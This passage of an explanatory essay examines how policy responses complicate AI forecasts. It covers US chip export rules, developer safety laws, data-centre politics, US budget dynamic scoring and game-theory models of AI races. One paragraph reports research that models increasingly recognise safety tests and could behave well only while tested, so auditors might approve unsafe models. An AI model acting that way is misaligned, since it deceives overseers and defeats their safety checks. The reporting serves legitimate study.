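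The new rule targets rented compute. Foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to companies based in China must get a US licence within 90 days or risk losing access to American chips. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for data centres that US companies operate.

Three weeks earlier, ServerNews had relayed a forecast that China's access to foreign cloud compute would grow from one million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The US government has now adopted a policy meant to prevent that growth. If the policy works well, Chinese companies could rent less compute at the end of 2027 than they do now, rather than more, as forecast. The forecast may still be nearly right if the policy works badly.

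Companies that see a rule coming can act before it takes effect. Suppose a company plans to buy 100 chips every quarter, then learns that a rule will limit it to 40 a quarter starting in the third. It buys 160 in the second quarter and stores the extra 60, then buys 40 in the third and still has 100 to install. The rule has no effect on the company's computing power until the fourth quarter, but its purchases rise by 60 percent and then fall by 75 percent. A forecaster who extended the second quarter's growth would get the direction of purchases wrong, and one who looked only at the fall would overestimate the rule's effect.

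The Commerce Department reduced this problem by skipping the usual period of notice and public comment, which gave chip buyers little warning. Chinese developers can't store rented computing time, but they can still use the 90 days to move a training run forward, finish it by mid-February 2027 and keep the model. Over the winter, the rule could therefore increase measured use of foreign data centres, which it was meant to reduce. Data centres that already own enough American chips may also decide that their Chinese customers are worth more than the right to buy new chips.

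### Rules on AI developers

Most rules for the companies that train leading models require them to document, test and report. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law. They also found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to a Reuters report from early December, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

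California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are binding laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama, Chen and Xu, 2026) summarises the two state laws, the Code of Practice and Illinois' SB 315 for developers' staff.

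The accord, the two state laws and the EU code add procedures but don't cap training compute or capability. The EU code comes closest to a limit, because developers that sign it have to assess whether a model's risks are acceptable and hold back if they aren't, though they choose the criteria themselves.

Added procedural requirements can still change a forecast's dates. If audits delayed every release by a month, the leading public score on the Epoch index, which rises 14 points a year, would always be a little over one point lower than without them, but it would rise at the same rate. The rate would fall only if the delays grew longer with each model, or if developers had to release each model and earn revenue from it before starting the next. Audits could even speed up the trend slightly if they reassured customers and investors who would otherwise have held back.

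Rules can also change what forecasters see. A rule that applies when a model goes on sale gives its developer a reason to use the model internally for longer. Public scores would then rise more slowly while capability kept rising inside the company. A deadline can have the opposite effect for a few weeks, because a developer may release a model early to avoid new standards.

Government procedures can limit a dangerous capability only if someone detects the danger first, and detection is getting harder. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) compared 19 tests of whether models behave as intended with 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because a test environment looked fake. A model that recognises a safety test could behave well only during the test, and an auditor would then approve a model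 that should have been stopped.

### Data centres and electricity

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may slow data centre construction, as investors feared, but any effect on compute will take time. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and President Trump can veto its bills, so states and counties are more likely to act first. Because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, a permit refused in early 2027 would mainly reduce the compute available from 2029.

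A company that can't build in one county can apply in another, or build abroad. A local ban may therefore leave the national total almost unchanged, though the second-choice site will often cost more and open later. If many states refuse at once, companies have fewer alternatives, and the same kind of ban reduces the national total much more. Councils that announce a future moratorium may also get a burst of applications before it starts, which would make construction look strongest shortly before it slows.

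Other public policies encourage data-centre construction instead. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. China supports construction by greatly expanding its power supply, and Yew and Wen think this could help it narrow the gap with the US (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). Satellite images of Horinger show that villages were demolished to make room for data centres. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang contrasts China's "engineering state" with a "lawyerly" America and argues that Americans must settle their fears of AI if they want to pull ahead. Arguments like this can make one country's construction a reason for the other to build more.

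But cheap power can't fully replace good chips in producing compute. Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment, but Huawei's chips get less computation from each megawatt than Nvidia's do. A forecaster who projected China's AI compute from its growth in electricity would overlook the effect of the export controls.

### The US–China talks

The US and China also discussed AI directly in 2026, but the talks have so far not limited its growth. According to AsiaOne, US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, but the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. Axios reported that the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September.

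Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The new chip rule took effect the same day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump described an agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details.

Later talks could speed up or slow the trend. The governments might agree to restrain their developers, or the US might relax its chip controls in exchange for something unrelated to AI, which would increase Chinese compute. American officials disagree about which approach to take. Before leaving for Asia, Trump said that one camp wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable. A forecaster looking a few years ahead therefore has to guess whether the next policy will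 tighten or loosen restrictions, and whether it will speed up or slow the trend.

### Has regulation changed the trends?

Sceptics have a good case on the measured trends, because a forecast made in 2024 that left out regulation would have lost very little accuracy. The leading score on the Epoch index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, while California, New York and the EU introduced rules. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, which Epoch AI found was above the earlier trend. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer and decided against it.

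These rules mostly require reports and were never meant to slow the trend, so a forecaster can learn little from its steady slope about what would happen under a limit on compute. The export controls are the main policy that did aim to limit growth. They have probably reduced China's share of the world's chips, but that doesn't reduce the global total if other buyers take the chips instead.

Governments also tend to act late and all at once. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Officials who wait often act only after an incident. American agencies had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but the Commerce Department published its 132-page rule only in November 2026, days after a scandal involving the company led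 Nvidia's chief executive to resign. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the revelations had weakened the case for selling chips to China and that policy was shifting towards tighter controls.

A smooth record provides little evidence about whether steps like these will happen. If the chance of an incident that leads to a strict limit is 10 percent a year, a forecaster who ignores such incidents will be right in nine years out of ten, but has a 41 percent chance of being wrong at least once within five years. The annual chance may also rise with the trend, because more capable models can cause more serious incidents.

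## What does the dispute over budget scoring show?

When a government changes a tax, people who owe more may respond by earning less or finding ways to avoid paying. In the United States, estimating a bill's effect on the federal budget is called scoring. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates spending, and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimate revenue. For thousands of bills, both have had to decide which responses to count. Economists and politicians have argued about those decisions for decades, and many of their arguments also apply to adding responses to a trend line.

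### Three levels of estimate

Suppose a country has 1,000 of taxable income and taxes it at 20 percent, so the government collects 200. It then raises the rate to 25 percent. In a static estimate, nobody reacts and revenue rises by 50. A conventional score includes people's direct reactions but holds total economic output fixed. For example, some people might take more of their pay as untaxed benefits, shrinking taxable income to 960. A dynamic score also includes the policy's effect on the whole economy. If people work and invest less, the economy might shrink enough to cut taxable income by another 1 percent, to 950.4.

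| Estimate | Taxable income | Revenue at 25 percent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1,000 | 250 | 50 |
| Conventional | 960 | 240 | 40 |
| Dynamic | 950.4 | 237.6 | 37.6 |

If the dynamic score is correct, the static estimate is a third too high. At higher tax rates, an estimate that leaves out responses can also get the direction of the revenue change wrong. Suppose the rate rises from 70 to 80 percent and taxable income falls from 1,000 to 850 in response. The static estimate is a gain of 100, but revenue falls from 700 to 680.

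People in the second example are less sensitive to tax than people in the first. The first increase cuts the share of extra income that people keep from 80 to 75 percent, a fall of about 6 percent, and their taxable income drops by 5 percent, which gives a response elasticity of about 0.8. The second increase cuts the share they keep from 30 to 20 percent, a fall of a third, and income drops by 15 percent, for an elasticity of only 0.45. Revenue still falls in the second example because the increase takes a much larger share of what people had been keeping, and because the government now loses 80 for every 100 of income that disappears, compared with 25 in the first. A forecaster who found that the response did little harm to revenue under mild conditions could therefore get the direction of the revenue change wrong under extreme ones, even if people had not become more sensitive.

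### What official estimates count

Official American budget estimates count many reactions to a policy, so Lynch and Gravelle (2023), in *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*, consider it imprecise to call them static, as critics often do. If Congress raised the corporate tax rate, the Joint Committee on Taxation would count the revenue lost when companies borrowed more, because returns on debt are taxed less, but not the revenue lost if companies invested less and so produced less. The Tax Policy Center's *What are dynamic scoring and dynamic analysis?* gives a simpler example: when estimating revenue from a cigarette tax, the agencies allow for people smoking less.

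These direct reactions can be large. *The Correct Way to Measure the Revenue Impact* (Mitchell 2002) describes JCT's estimates for phasing out the federal estate tax. The estimated ten-year cost rose from $186 billion to $306 billion in about a month of 2001. JCT's staff explained that if the gift tax ended too, wealthy parents would give assets to children who paid lower rates of income tax, which would make the tax cut more expensive. The staff could count this reaction without modelling the whole economy. Mitchell, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours lower taxes, objected that they had ignored other reactions, such as extra investment, that would have made the cut cheaper.

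Counting only some reactions to a bill can be worse than counting none. *Dynamic Scoring* (Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams, 2024) shows this with immigration bills. A conventional score holds total output fixed, so every dollar a new immigrant earns must replace a dollar that somebody else would have earned, and the score includes no extra tax revenue. But it does include the benefits that immigrants receive, so almost any bill that admits more people appears to increase the deficit.

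In 2022 CBO estimated, using its conventional method, that giving more green cards to people with advanced science degrees would cost $3.1 billion over a decade. For a similar bill in 2014, it had counted the immigrants' own earnings and taxes and estimated that deficits would fall by $110 billion. The bills weren't identical, but a later study applied both methods to a single proposal and also found a cost with the first and savings with the second. An estimate of zero would have been more accurate than the conventional one.

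CBO has made this exception for four immigration bills because it thought the assumption of fixed employment was "highly implausible" when a bill would bring in many new workers. This fairly simple correction captures most of the effect. CBO expected the surge in immigration that began in 2022 to reduce deficits by about $900 billion over ten years. It attributed about $600 billion of that directly to the immigrants' taxes and benefits, and the rest to effects on the wider economy.

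### The rules in Congress

The House of Representatives first mentioned dynamic estimates in its rules in 1997 and has changed its instructions several times since.

| Years | Bills covered | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | Major tax bills | Optional, for information only |
| 2003–2014 | Tax bills from the House tax committee | Required where possible, sometimes as a range |
| 2015–2018 | Major bills on taxes or mandatory spending | A single dollar figure |
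| 2019–2022 | No explicit rule | On request |
| From 2023 | Major bills on taxes or mandatory spending | A single dollar figure |

Mandatory spending, such as Medicare, continues without a yearly vote. The rules have never covered the annual bills that fund most government agencies. A bill counts as major if it changes the budget in any year by at least 0.25 percent of national output, now between $70 billion and $100 billion, or if certain committee leaders designate it as major. Elmendorf and colleagues checked about 2,700 CBO estimates from 2019 to early 2024 and found that very few reached the 0.25 percent threshold.

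The change to a single figure in 2015 made the estimates easier to use but hid how much the models disagreed. When JCT analysed a proposed tax reform in 2014, the estimated increase in output ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 percent, depending on the model and its assumptions. CBO's analysis of the president's budget two years later included 16 estimates, from 0.7 to 2.8 percent. Under the new rule, JCT took a weighted average of its models' results. According to Lynch and Gravelle, it published the weights but not each model's result, so readers could no longer see whether the choice of model mattered.

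The Tax Policy Center describes these figures as part of the official score, while the Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring for Tax Legislation* (2025) says they are separate from it. In practice, Congress has used them for information, not to decide whether a bill breaks its budget rules.

### Taxing everything above $200,000

In 1988 Senator Robert Packwood asked JCT how much the government would raise by taking all income above $200,000 a year. Mitchell, citing JCT's letter, reports an estimate of $104 billion in the first year, $204 billion in the second and $299 billion in the fifth, which means it grew by about 14 percent a year after the second year. The staff apparently assumed that high incomes would keep growing even though the government would take everything above $200,000.

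Packwood thought this was absurd, and it was absurd as a prediction. When he made a similar request in 1994, JCT reported how much income people had above the threshold and warned that a lasting 100 percent tax would substantially reduce both that income and tax receipts. With that warning, the figure was a reasonable baseline projection.

Mitchell also describes a less extreme error that is closer to what AI forecasters do. In 1986 Congress raised the tax rate on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets such as shares, from 20 to 28 percent. Investors rushed to sell before the increase, and sales then fell by more than half. In 1990 CBO still expected gains to grow as fast as they had in the early 1980s, when the rate was lower. Actual gains were usually less than half of what it projected. CBO had made the mistake that the Lucas critique describes. A recession in 1990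 and 1991 probably explains part of the shortfall, though, so Mitchell may attribute too much of it to the tax increase.

Some of Mitchell's other examples are weaker evidence about responses. JCT expected a tax on oil companies' windfall profits to raise $184.5 billion from 1980 to 1985, but the tax raised $77.7 billion. Mitchell concedes that the main cause was probably President Reagan's decision to end price controls on oil, which JCT could not have foreseen.

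### The tax cuts of 2017 and 2025

Congress passed a large tax cut in December 2017. In its conventional score, the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimated that the law would add $1.456 trillion to deficits over ten years. JCT's dynamic score, which included the law's effects on the overall economy, was $1.071 trillion, about 26 percent less. JCT expected the law to raise output by an average of 0.7 percent, which would produce more taxable income.

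That was a large offset. The Congressional Research Service concludes from evidence on how people respond to taxes that extra work and saving typically recover only 3 to 8 percent of the revenue lost to a tax cut, and may recover nothing. A worker who keeps more of each extra dollar has a reason to work longer, but can also earn the same income in fewer hours, and either effect may be stronger. The comparison with JCT's 26 percent isn't exact, because JCT also counted the boost from people having more money to spend. But economists have since lowered their estimates of the 2017 law's effects several times, as Mark Mazur pointed out in the discussion published with Elmendorf and colleagues' paper.

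In May 2025 the House passed the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which extended and expanded the 2017 tax cuts. The White House argued that many of the cuts would pay for themselves. The full title of the Council of Economic Advisers' *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) includes the phrase "Historic Prosperity and Deficit Reduction". But when CBO and JCT included the bill's effects on the economy, its estimated ten-year cost rose from $2.4 trillion to $2.8 trillion, according to Axios' *Trump's budget bill gets a new, bigger price tag* (2025).

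The agencies did expect the bill to increase growth. According to Fox Business' *Deficits from 'big beautiful bill' to rise nearly $2.8T*, the extra output would reduce deficits by $85 billion, or about 3.5 percent of the conventional cost. But Fortune (2025) reported that they also expected higher interest rates to add $441 billion to the government's interest payments on debt it would have had anyway.

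The American Action Forum's *CBO’s Dynamic Score of the OBBBA* puts the rise in interest rates at only 0.14 percentage points for ten-year government bonds. But the government owed the public about $28 trillion in 2024, and 0.14 percent of that is $39 billion a year, or nearly $400 billion over a decade. Higher interest rates had offset only a little of the benefit of growth in the 2017 estimate, but by 2025 the government had far more debt, so each small rise in rates cost it more. Advocates of the tax cuts had correctly expected people to respond, but had underestimated the cost of the rise in interest rates, which was also a response to the cuts.

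Readers can easily exaggerate the difference between the two scores by mixing sources. CBO's figures leave out interest on the money the bill would make the government borrow, while the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, includes it. CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* gives a conventional cost of $3.0 trillion and a dynamic cost of $3.4 trillion. Comparing CBO's $2.4 trillion with CRFB's $3.4 trillion would more than double the apparent effect of the responses.

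In other models, too, growth offset little or none of the bill's cost. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The House-Passed Reconciliation Bill* (2025) estimated a conventional cost of $2.7 trillion and a dynamic cost of $3.1 trillion. Page, in *House’s One Big Beautiful Bill Modestly Boosts Short-Term Growth, Hurts Long-Term Outlook*, reports the Tax Policy Center's estimate that growth would offset less than 10 percent of the cost. In the center's model, the bill raises output by about 0.4 percent on average up to 2034, but lowers it within 25 years as government debt builds up. The direction of the bill's effect on output therefore depends on whether the forecast is for 2030 or 2050.

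Congress changed the bill before President Trump signed it in July 2025, and CBO later published a new dynamic estimate, in which economic responses had a smaller effect. According to CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, they add $125 billion to the law's cost up to 2034, compared with $432 billion for the House bill. Changes to the bill or to CBO's methods may explain the difference.

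The Congressional Budget Office's *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026) explains how the newer estimate works. CBO divides households into two groups. Those that can't borrow or save spend all of any extra income in the year they receive it, while the rest spend 2 cents of each extra dollar of expected lifetime income. CBO then estimates that an extra dollar of demand raises output by 97 cents in the first quarter and by less in the next two. From the fourth quarter to the eighth, it lowers output slightly, partly because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reacts to higher inflation.

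The quarterly effects add up to $1.15 after one year but only 50 cents after two. A forecaster who counted responses for just one year would therefore estimate more than twice the two-year total. CBO is also unsure of the size of the effect, with a first-year range of 38 cents to $1.90.

Even a dynamic score isn't a prediction of the budget, because CBO assumes that current laws will generally stay in place. CBO warns that later changes to tariffs and immigration policy will make the actual results differ from its estimate. The score includes the responses of households, companies and the Federal Reserve, but not any future response by Congress.

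### Should Congress use dynamic scores more often?

Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, and his colleagues want Congress to consider using dynamic scores in more areas of policy, though not for every bill. They argue that the line between the reactions the agencies count and those they leave out makes little economic sense. A more generous benefit may lead someone to claim it and work fewer hours. A conventional score includes the claim but not the lost hours, even though the same person made both decisions for the same reason.

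They also argue that leaving out a response amounts to estimating it at zero, which is often known to be wrong. Economists have studied some of the missing responses, such as the effect of taxes on work, more thoroughly than many that the agencies already include. Finding that a response is small can also be useful, as it was in the 2025 estimate, when a bill's supporters say the response is huge.

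The most common objection to including responses in a budget estimate is that their effects are uncertain. Elmendorf and colleagues test this objection with a simple example in which the true effect of a response is equally likely to be −1, 0, 1 or 2. They compare four estimators by root mean square error, which measures the typical error and gives extra weight to large errors.

| Estimator | Estimates when the truth is −1, 0, 1, 2 | Typical error |
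|---|---|---|
| Leaves the response out | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 |
| Knows only the average | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Gets the order right and makes cautious estimates | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.6 |
| Gets the order right but exaggerates | −3, −1, 2, 4 | 1.6 |

An estimator who understands the response but exaggerates its size does worse than one who ignores it. Estimators would therefore have good reason to leave a response out if they habitually exaggerated it, but not just because they were uncertain about it.

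The choice of model is harder to defend. JCT's 2014 results differed by a factor of 16, and a weighted average of such results depends heavily on the chosen weights. Results can also depend on assumptions outside the policy. CBO once analysed the same increase in infrastructure spending under two assumptions about how the government would fund it. If the government cut other spending, effects on the economy would reduce the cost by about a third. If it borrowed the money, they would increase the cost by about a quarter, because the borrowing would raise interest rates and displace some private investment.

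Alan Auerbach said in the discussion of the paper that, to score a 20 percent tariff on all imports, CBO would have to guess whether other countries would retaliate. It might also have to tell members of Congress what it expected them to do about larger deficits. Neither question has a standard answer that a model can supply.

Critics worry at least as much about political pressure. Deborah Lucas, a financial economist who once worked at CBO (not the Robert Lucas of the Lucas critique), opposes routine dynamic scoring. In a comment on Elmendorf and colleagues, Lucas compares budget scores to a price system that helps Congress choose between competing uses of money. The scores work this way because members who disagree about almost everything else accept the same numbers. That agreement is fragile, and every added judgement about economic growth gives the losing side another reason to reject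 the score. For example, supporters of infrastructure spending believe it raises productivity, while opponents think much of it is waste, and CBO has mostly been able to stay out of that argument.

The pressure comes from both parties. William Hoagland, another commentator and a former CBO employee, notes that both candidates in the 2024 presidential election said growth would pay for their plans. He also warns that Congress treats taxes and spending unequally. Under the current rules, the score for a research tax credit could include the growth it causes, while the score for a direct research grant with the same effect could not.

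Elmendorf and colleagues reply that conventional scores also require disputed judgements, such as how many people will sign up for subsidised health insurance, and that the agencies have kept their credibility by explaining their methods. The 2025 bill partly supports them, because CBO and JCT published a dynamic estimate that embarrassed the White House and the majority in Congress. This shows that their dynamic scores don't always favour the people in power. But it is only one case, and a government that disliked the result could still press for different models later.

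The practical objection to dynamic scoring concerns workload and timing. CBO publishes about 700 estimates a year, and JCT received more than 7,000 requests in 2017. Congress often finishes a bill with a rush of amendments. Marc Goldwein pointed out that members might then have to compare a dynamic score for the original bill with conventional scores for the amendments, which could be worse than using conventional scores for everything.

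Lucas suggests a compromise in which the agencies would count changes in how much people work, save and invest when these follow directly from a bill, but continue to hold total output, productivity, inflation and interest rates fixed. This would correct the error in immigration scores without requiring a model of the whole economy. But it would have left out the $441 billion in interest that made the 2025 bill more expensive. For that bill, counting only the direct effects on work and investment would probably have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

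### Lessons for other forecasts

When a forecaster isn't sure how strong a response will be, including an estimate of it still improves the forecast if the estimate has the right sign and is less than twice the true size. For example, if investors' caution will cut chip purchases by 10 percent, estimating a cut of anywhere between zero and 20 percent is more accurate than ignoring the response. Estimating a 25 percent cut, or any increase, is less accurate than ignoring it.

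By this test, JCT's estimate of a 26 percent offset for the 2017 tax law improved on the conventional score only if the true offset was more than 13 percent. If the Congressional Research Service's range of 3 to 8 percent is right for that law, the conventional score was more accurate.

The test also gives forecasters a reason to use a smaller number than their best guess, which is called shrinking. In the example with four estimators, halving the exaggerated estimates gives −1.5, −0.5, 1 and 2. The typical error falls from 1.6 to about 0.35, and the worst method becomes the best. In practice nobody knows exactly how much to shrink, but a forecaster with little evidence about the size of a response should usually adjust the forecast only modestly. Shrinking can't help if the estimate has the wrong sign. Someone who doesn't know whether a limit on pretraining loss would make AI development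 safer or more dangerous should show both cases instead of averaging them into a small effect.

Forecasters also need to count the costs that come with a favourable response. Supporters of the 2025 tax bill counted the growth they expected from it but played down the interest on the debt. A forecast of AI investment has the same gap if it assumes that better models will attract more money but leaves out the effect on borrowing costs when cloud companies and developers all try to raise money at once. The infrastructure example suggests that forecasters should ask where the money will come from before they estimate what it will achieve.

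For years, JCT has often shown the conventional estimate, the effect of changes in the economy, and the total as separate numbers, and this may be the most useful practice for AI forecasters to copy. They could publish the trend, the adjustment for each response, and the final prediction. Readers who expect investors to be less cautious than the forecast assumes could then replace that one adjustment and keep the rest. Readers could also compare two policies against the same trend even if they disagreed about where the trend was heading.

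## Why are AI developers unlike taxpayers?

To publish a separate adjustment for developers' responses, a forecaster first has to estimate how strongly developers respond. Economists can estimate this for taxpayers because millions of people have lived through many tax changes. But only a few companies train the leading AI models, and they react to one another, so a record of steady growth can be consistent with two quite different futures.

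### How economists measure taxpayers' responses

*The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2009) reviews research on how reported income responds to tax rates. The response elasticity in this research is the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. The most reliable longer-run estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.4.

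An economist can put such a figure straight into a forecast. When a government raises its top tax rate slightly, people's responses cost it this share of the extra revenue it would otherwise collect:

share lost = a × e × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the current top rate, e is the elasticity, and a depends on how incomes are spread among the richest taxpayers. In the United States a is about 1.6. At a top rate of 35 percent, the government would lose between 10 and 34 percent of the extra revenue. It gains money in either case, so an economist who picks the wrong elasticity from this range gets only the size of the gain wrong.

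Economists needed many tax changes to narrow the range this far. Early studies relied on the American tax cuts of 1981 and 1986 and produced much higher elasticities, partly because top incomes were also rising for other reasons. Congress then raised the top rate in 1990 and 1993, which helped researchers separate the effect of taxes from the general rise in inequality. Danish researchers had even better data, with tax returns for the whole population and two decades of reforms that raised some rates and lowered others.

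Large groups are also easier to predict because individual surprises cancel out. Suppose each person's response typically differs from the expected one by 50 percentage points, in a random direction. If people respond independently, the average response will typically be off by 0.05 points for a million people and by 29 points for three. If the three copy one another, their average will typically be off by the full 50 points.

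Finally, taxpayers have little reason to react to the estimate itself. Someone who reads that economists expect high earners to report 2 percent less income gains nothing by changing their own plans to match.

### What developers know and what they publish

AI developers react to one another, as Anthropic did when it published its pretraining loss soon after OpenAI published its own. Forecasters also have almost no history from which to estimate how developers would respond to a limit, because no government has yet capped the training compute of the leading American developers.

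Developers also see the trend before anyone else. OpenAI's managers had nine months to plan spending and research around the faster fall in pretraining loss before the company published the figures. Taxpayers know their own plans better than the government does, but no taxpayer has private data on the national trend.

Developers may never publish some of the most useful figures. Sarma and colleagues want them to track what share of their AI research is done by AI, which they consider the most relevant early sign of a sudden acceleration. They expect individual companies to be reluctant to share the results, which could help competitors or cause trouble with regulators.

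When developers do publish results, they can choose a flattering measure or influence the measure itself. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the maths benchmark in Todd's forecasts, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and entered it on a public leaderboard, but the model it released was substantially different. Sarma and colleagues also cite research showing that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report.

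Developers can make AI progress look faster than it is by training models for a published test, or slower by keeping their best models private. An outsider can't easily tell which effect is larger.

Forecasts can also help developers raise money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the dates company leaders give for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, often reflect funding cycles and competition. In September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "a few thousand days" until superintelligence. Four months later he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

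Such statements are weak evidence of a financial motive, because someone who sincerely expected rapid progress would make them too. Some leaders' dates have hardly moved. In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2025 the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Todd also found that company heads' recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic.

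### A game with two developers

Suppose there are only two developers, and each can either race or pace. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The table gives one developer's payoff, in invented units, for each combination of choices.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival paces, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

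Now suppose the payoff from racing while a rival paces falls from 4 to 2.5, because inspectors can detect it or the public turns against the developer that races. If its rival paces, a developer now does better by pacing too, for a payoff of 3. If its rival races, it still does better by racing. It is now stable for both to race or for both to pace, because neither can gain by changing its choice alone. This is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating but can each catch a rabbit alone.

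A forecaster can't tell from past data which outcome will follow. Suppose both developers raced for five years under the first set of payoffs, capability doubled every seven months, and the payoff for racing alone then fell to 2.5. If each developer expects the other to keep racing, the trend continues. If each expects the other to pace, the trend slows at once. The five years of data are the same in both cases.

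Measuring an elasticity wouldn't help a forecaster. If public pressure first cuts the payoff from 4 to 3.1, both developers still race, so the measured elasticity is zero. A much smaller further cut, to 2.9, then makes mutual pacing stable.

The outcome then depends on what the developers believe about each other. If a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability q, pacing is worth 1 + 2q on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5q, so pacing is better when q is above two thirds. A developer that lowers its estimate of q from 70 to 60 percent will therefore switch from pacing to racing. A prominent forecast that everyone will race could change beliefs by that much and so come true. A forecast that both will pace could come true in the same way. The game therefore has two fixed points, and a forecaster who wants only to be accurate has no reason to prefer either.

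Company leaders have described their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from January 2026 in which Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. But saying this did not commit either company to anything, and a company that intended to race regardless could have said the same.

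The risk of disaster can be enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even without inspectors. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, considers two sides that could each build superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from a disaster and p the chance that building it causes one. A side that builds while the other pauses expects (1 − p)W − pD, compared with zero if both pause. Mutual pausing is therefore stable when p is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equal. One reader objected that W could be larger than D, which would put the threshold above 50 percent. Nobody can measure the ratio of D to W, and the leaders who decide whether to build may disagree about it.

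### Formal models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing.

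Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut adds a risk x of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

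The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they know nothing about capability. When they know everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind. Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 also reduces the risk for two teams that know each other's capability, from 42 percent to 23 percent.

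Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Like the developers in the first game, these teams can be stuck with an outcome none of them wants. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives each team's expected payoff. With two teams, no information, and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.5.

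The teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival for taking care or punish it for rushing. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later paper, allows for this by having teams choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Some teams follow safety precautions only conditionally. The teams share the income from the products they have already built, and a team that develops unsafely may be found out and earn nothing that round.

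Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a constant disaster rate that would make racing exactly as costly as the actual, rising risk does:

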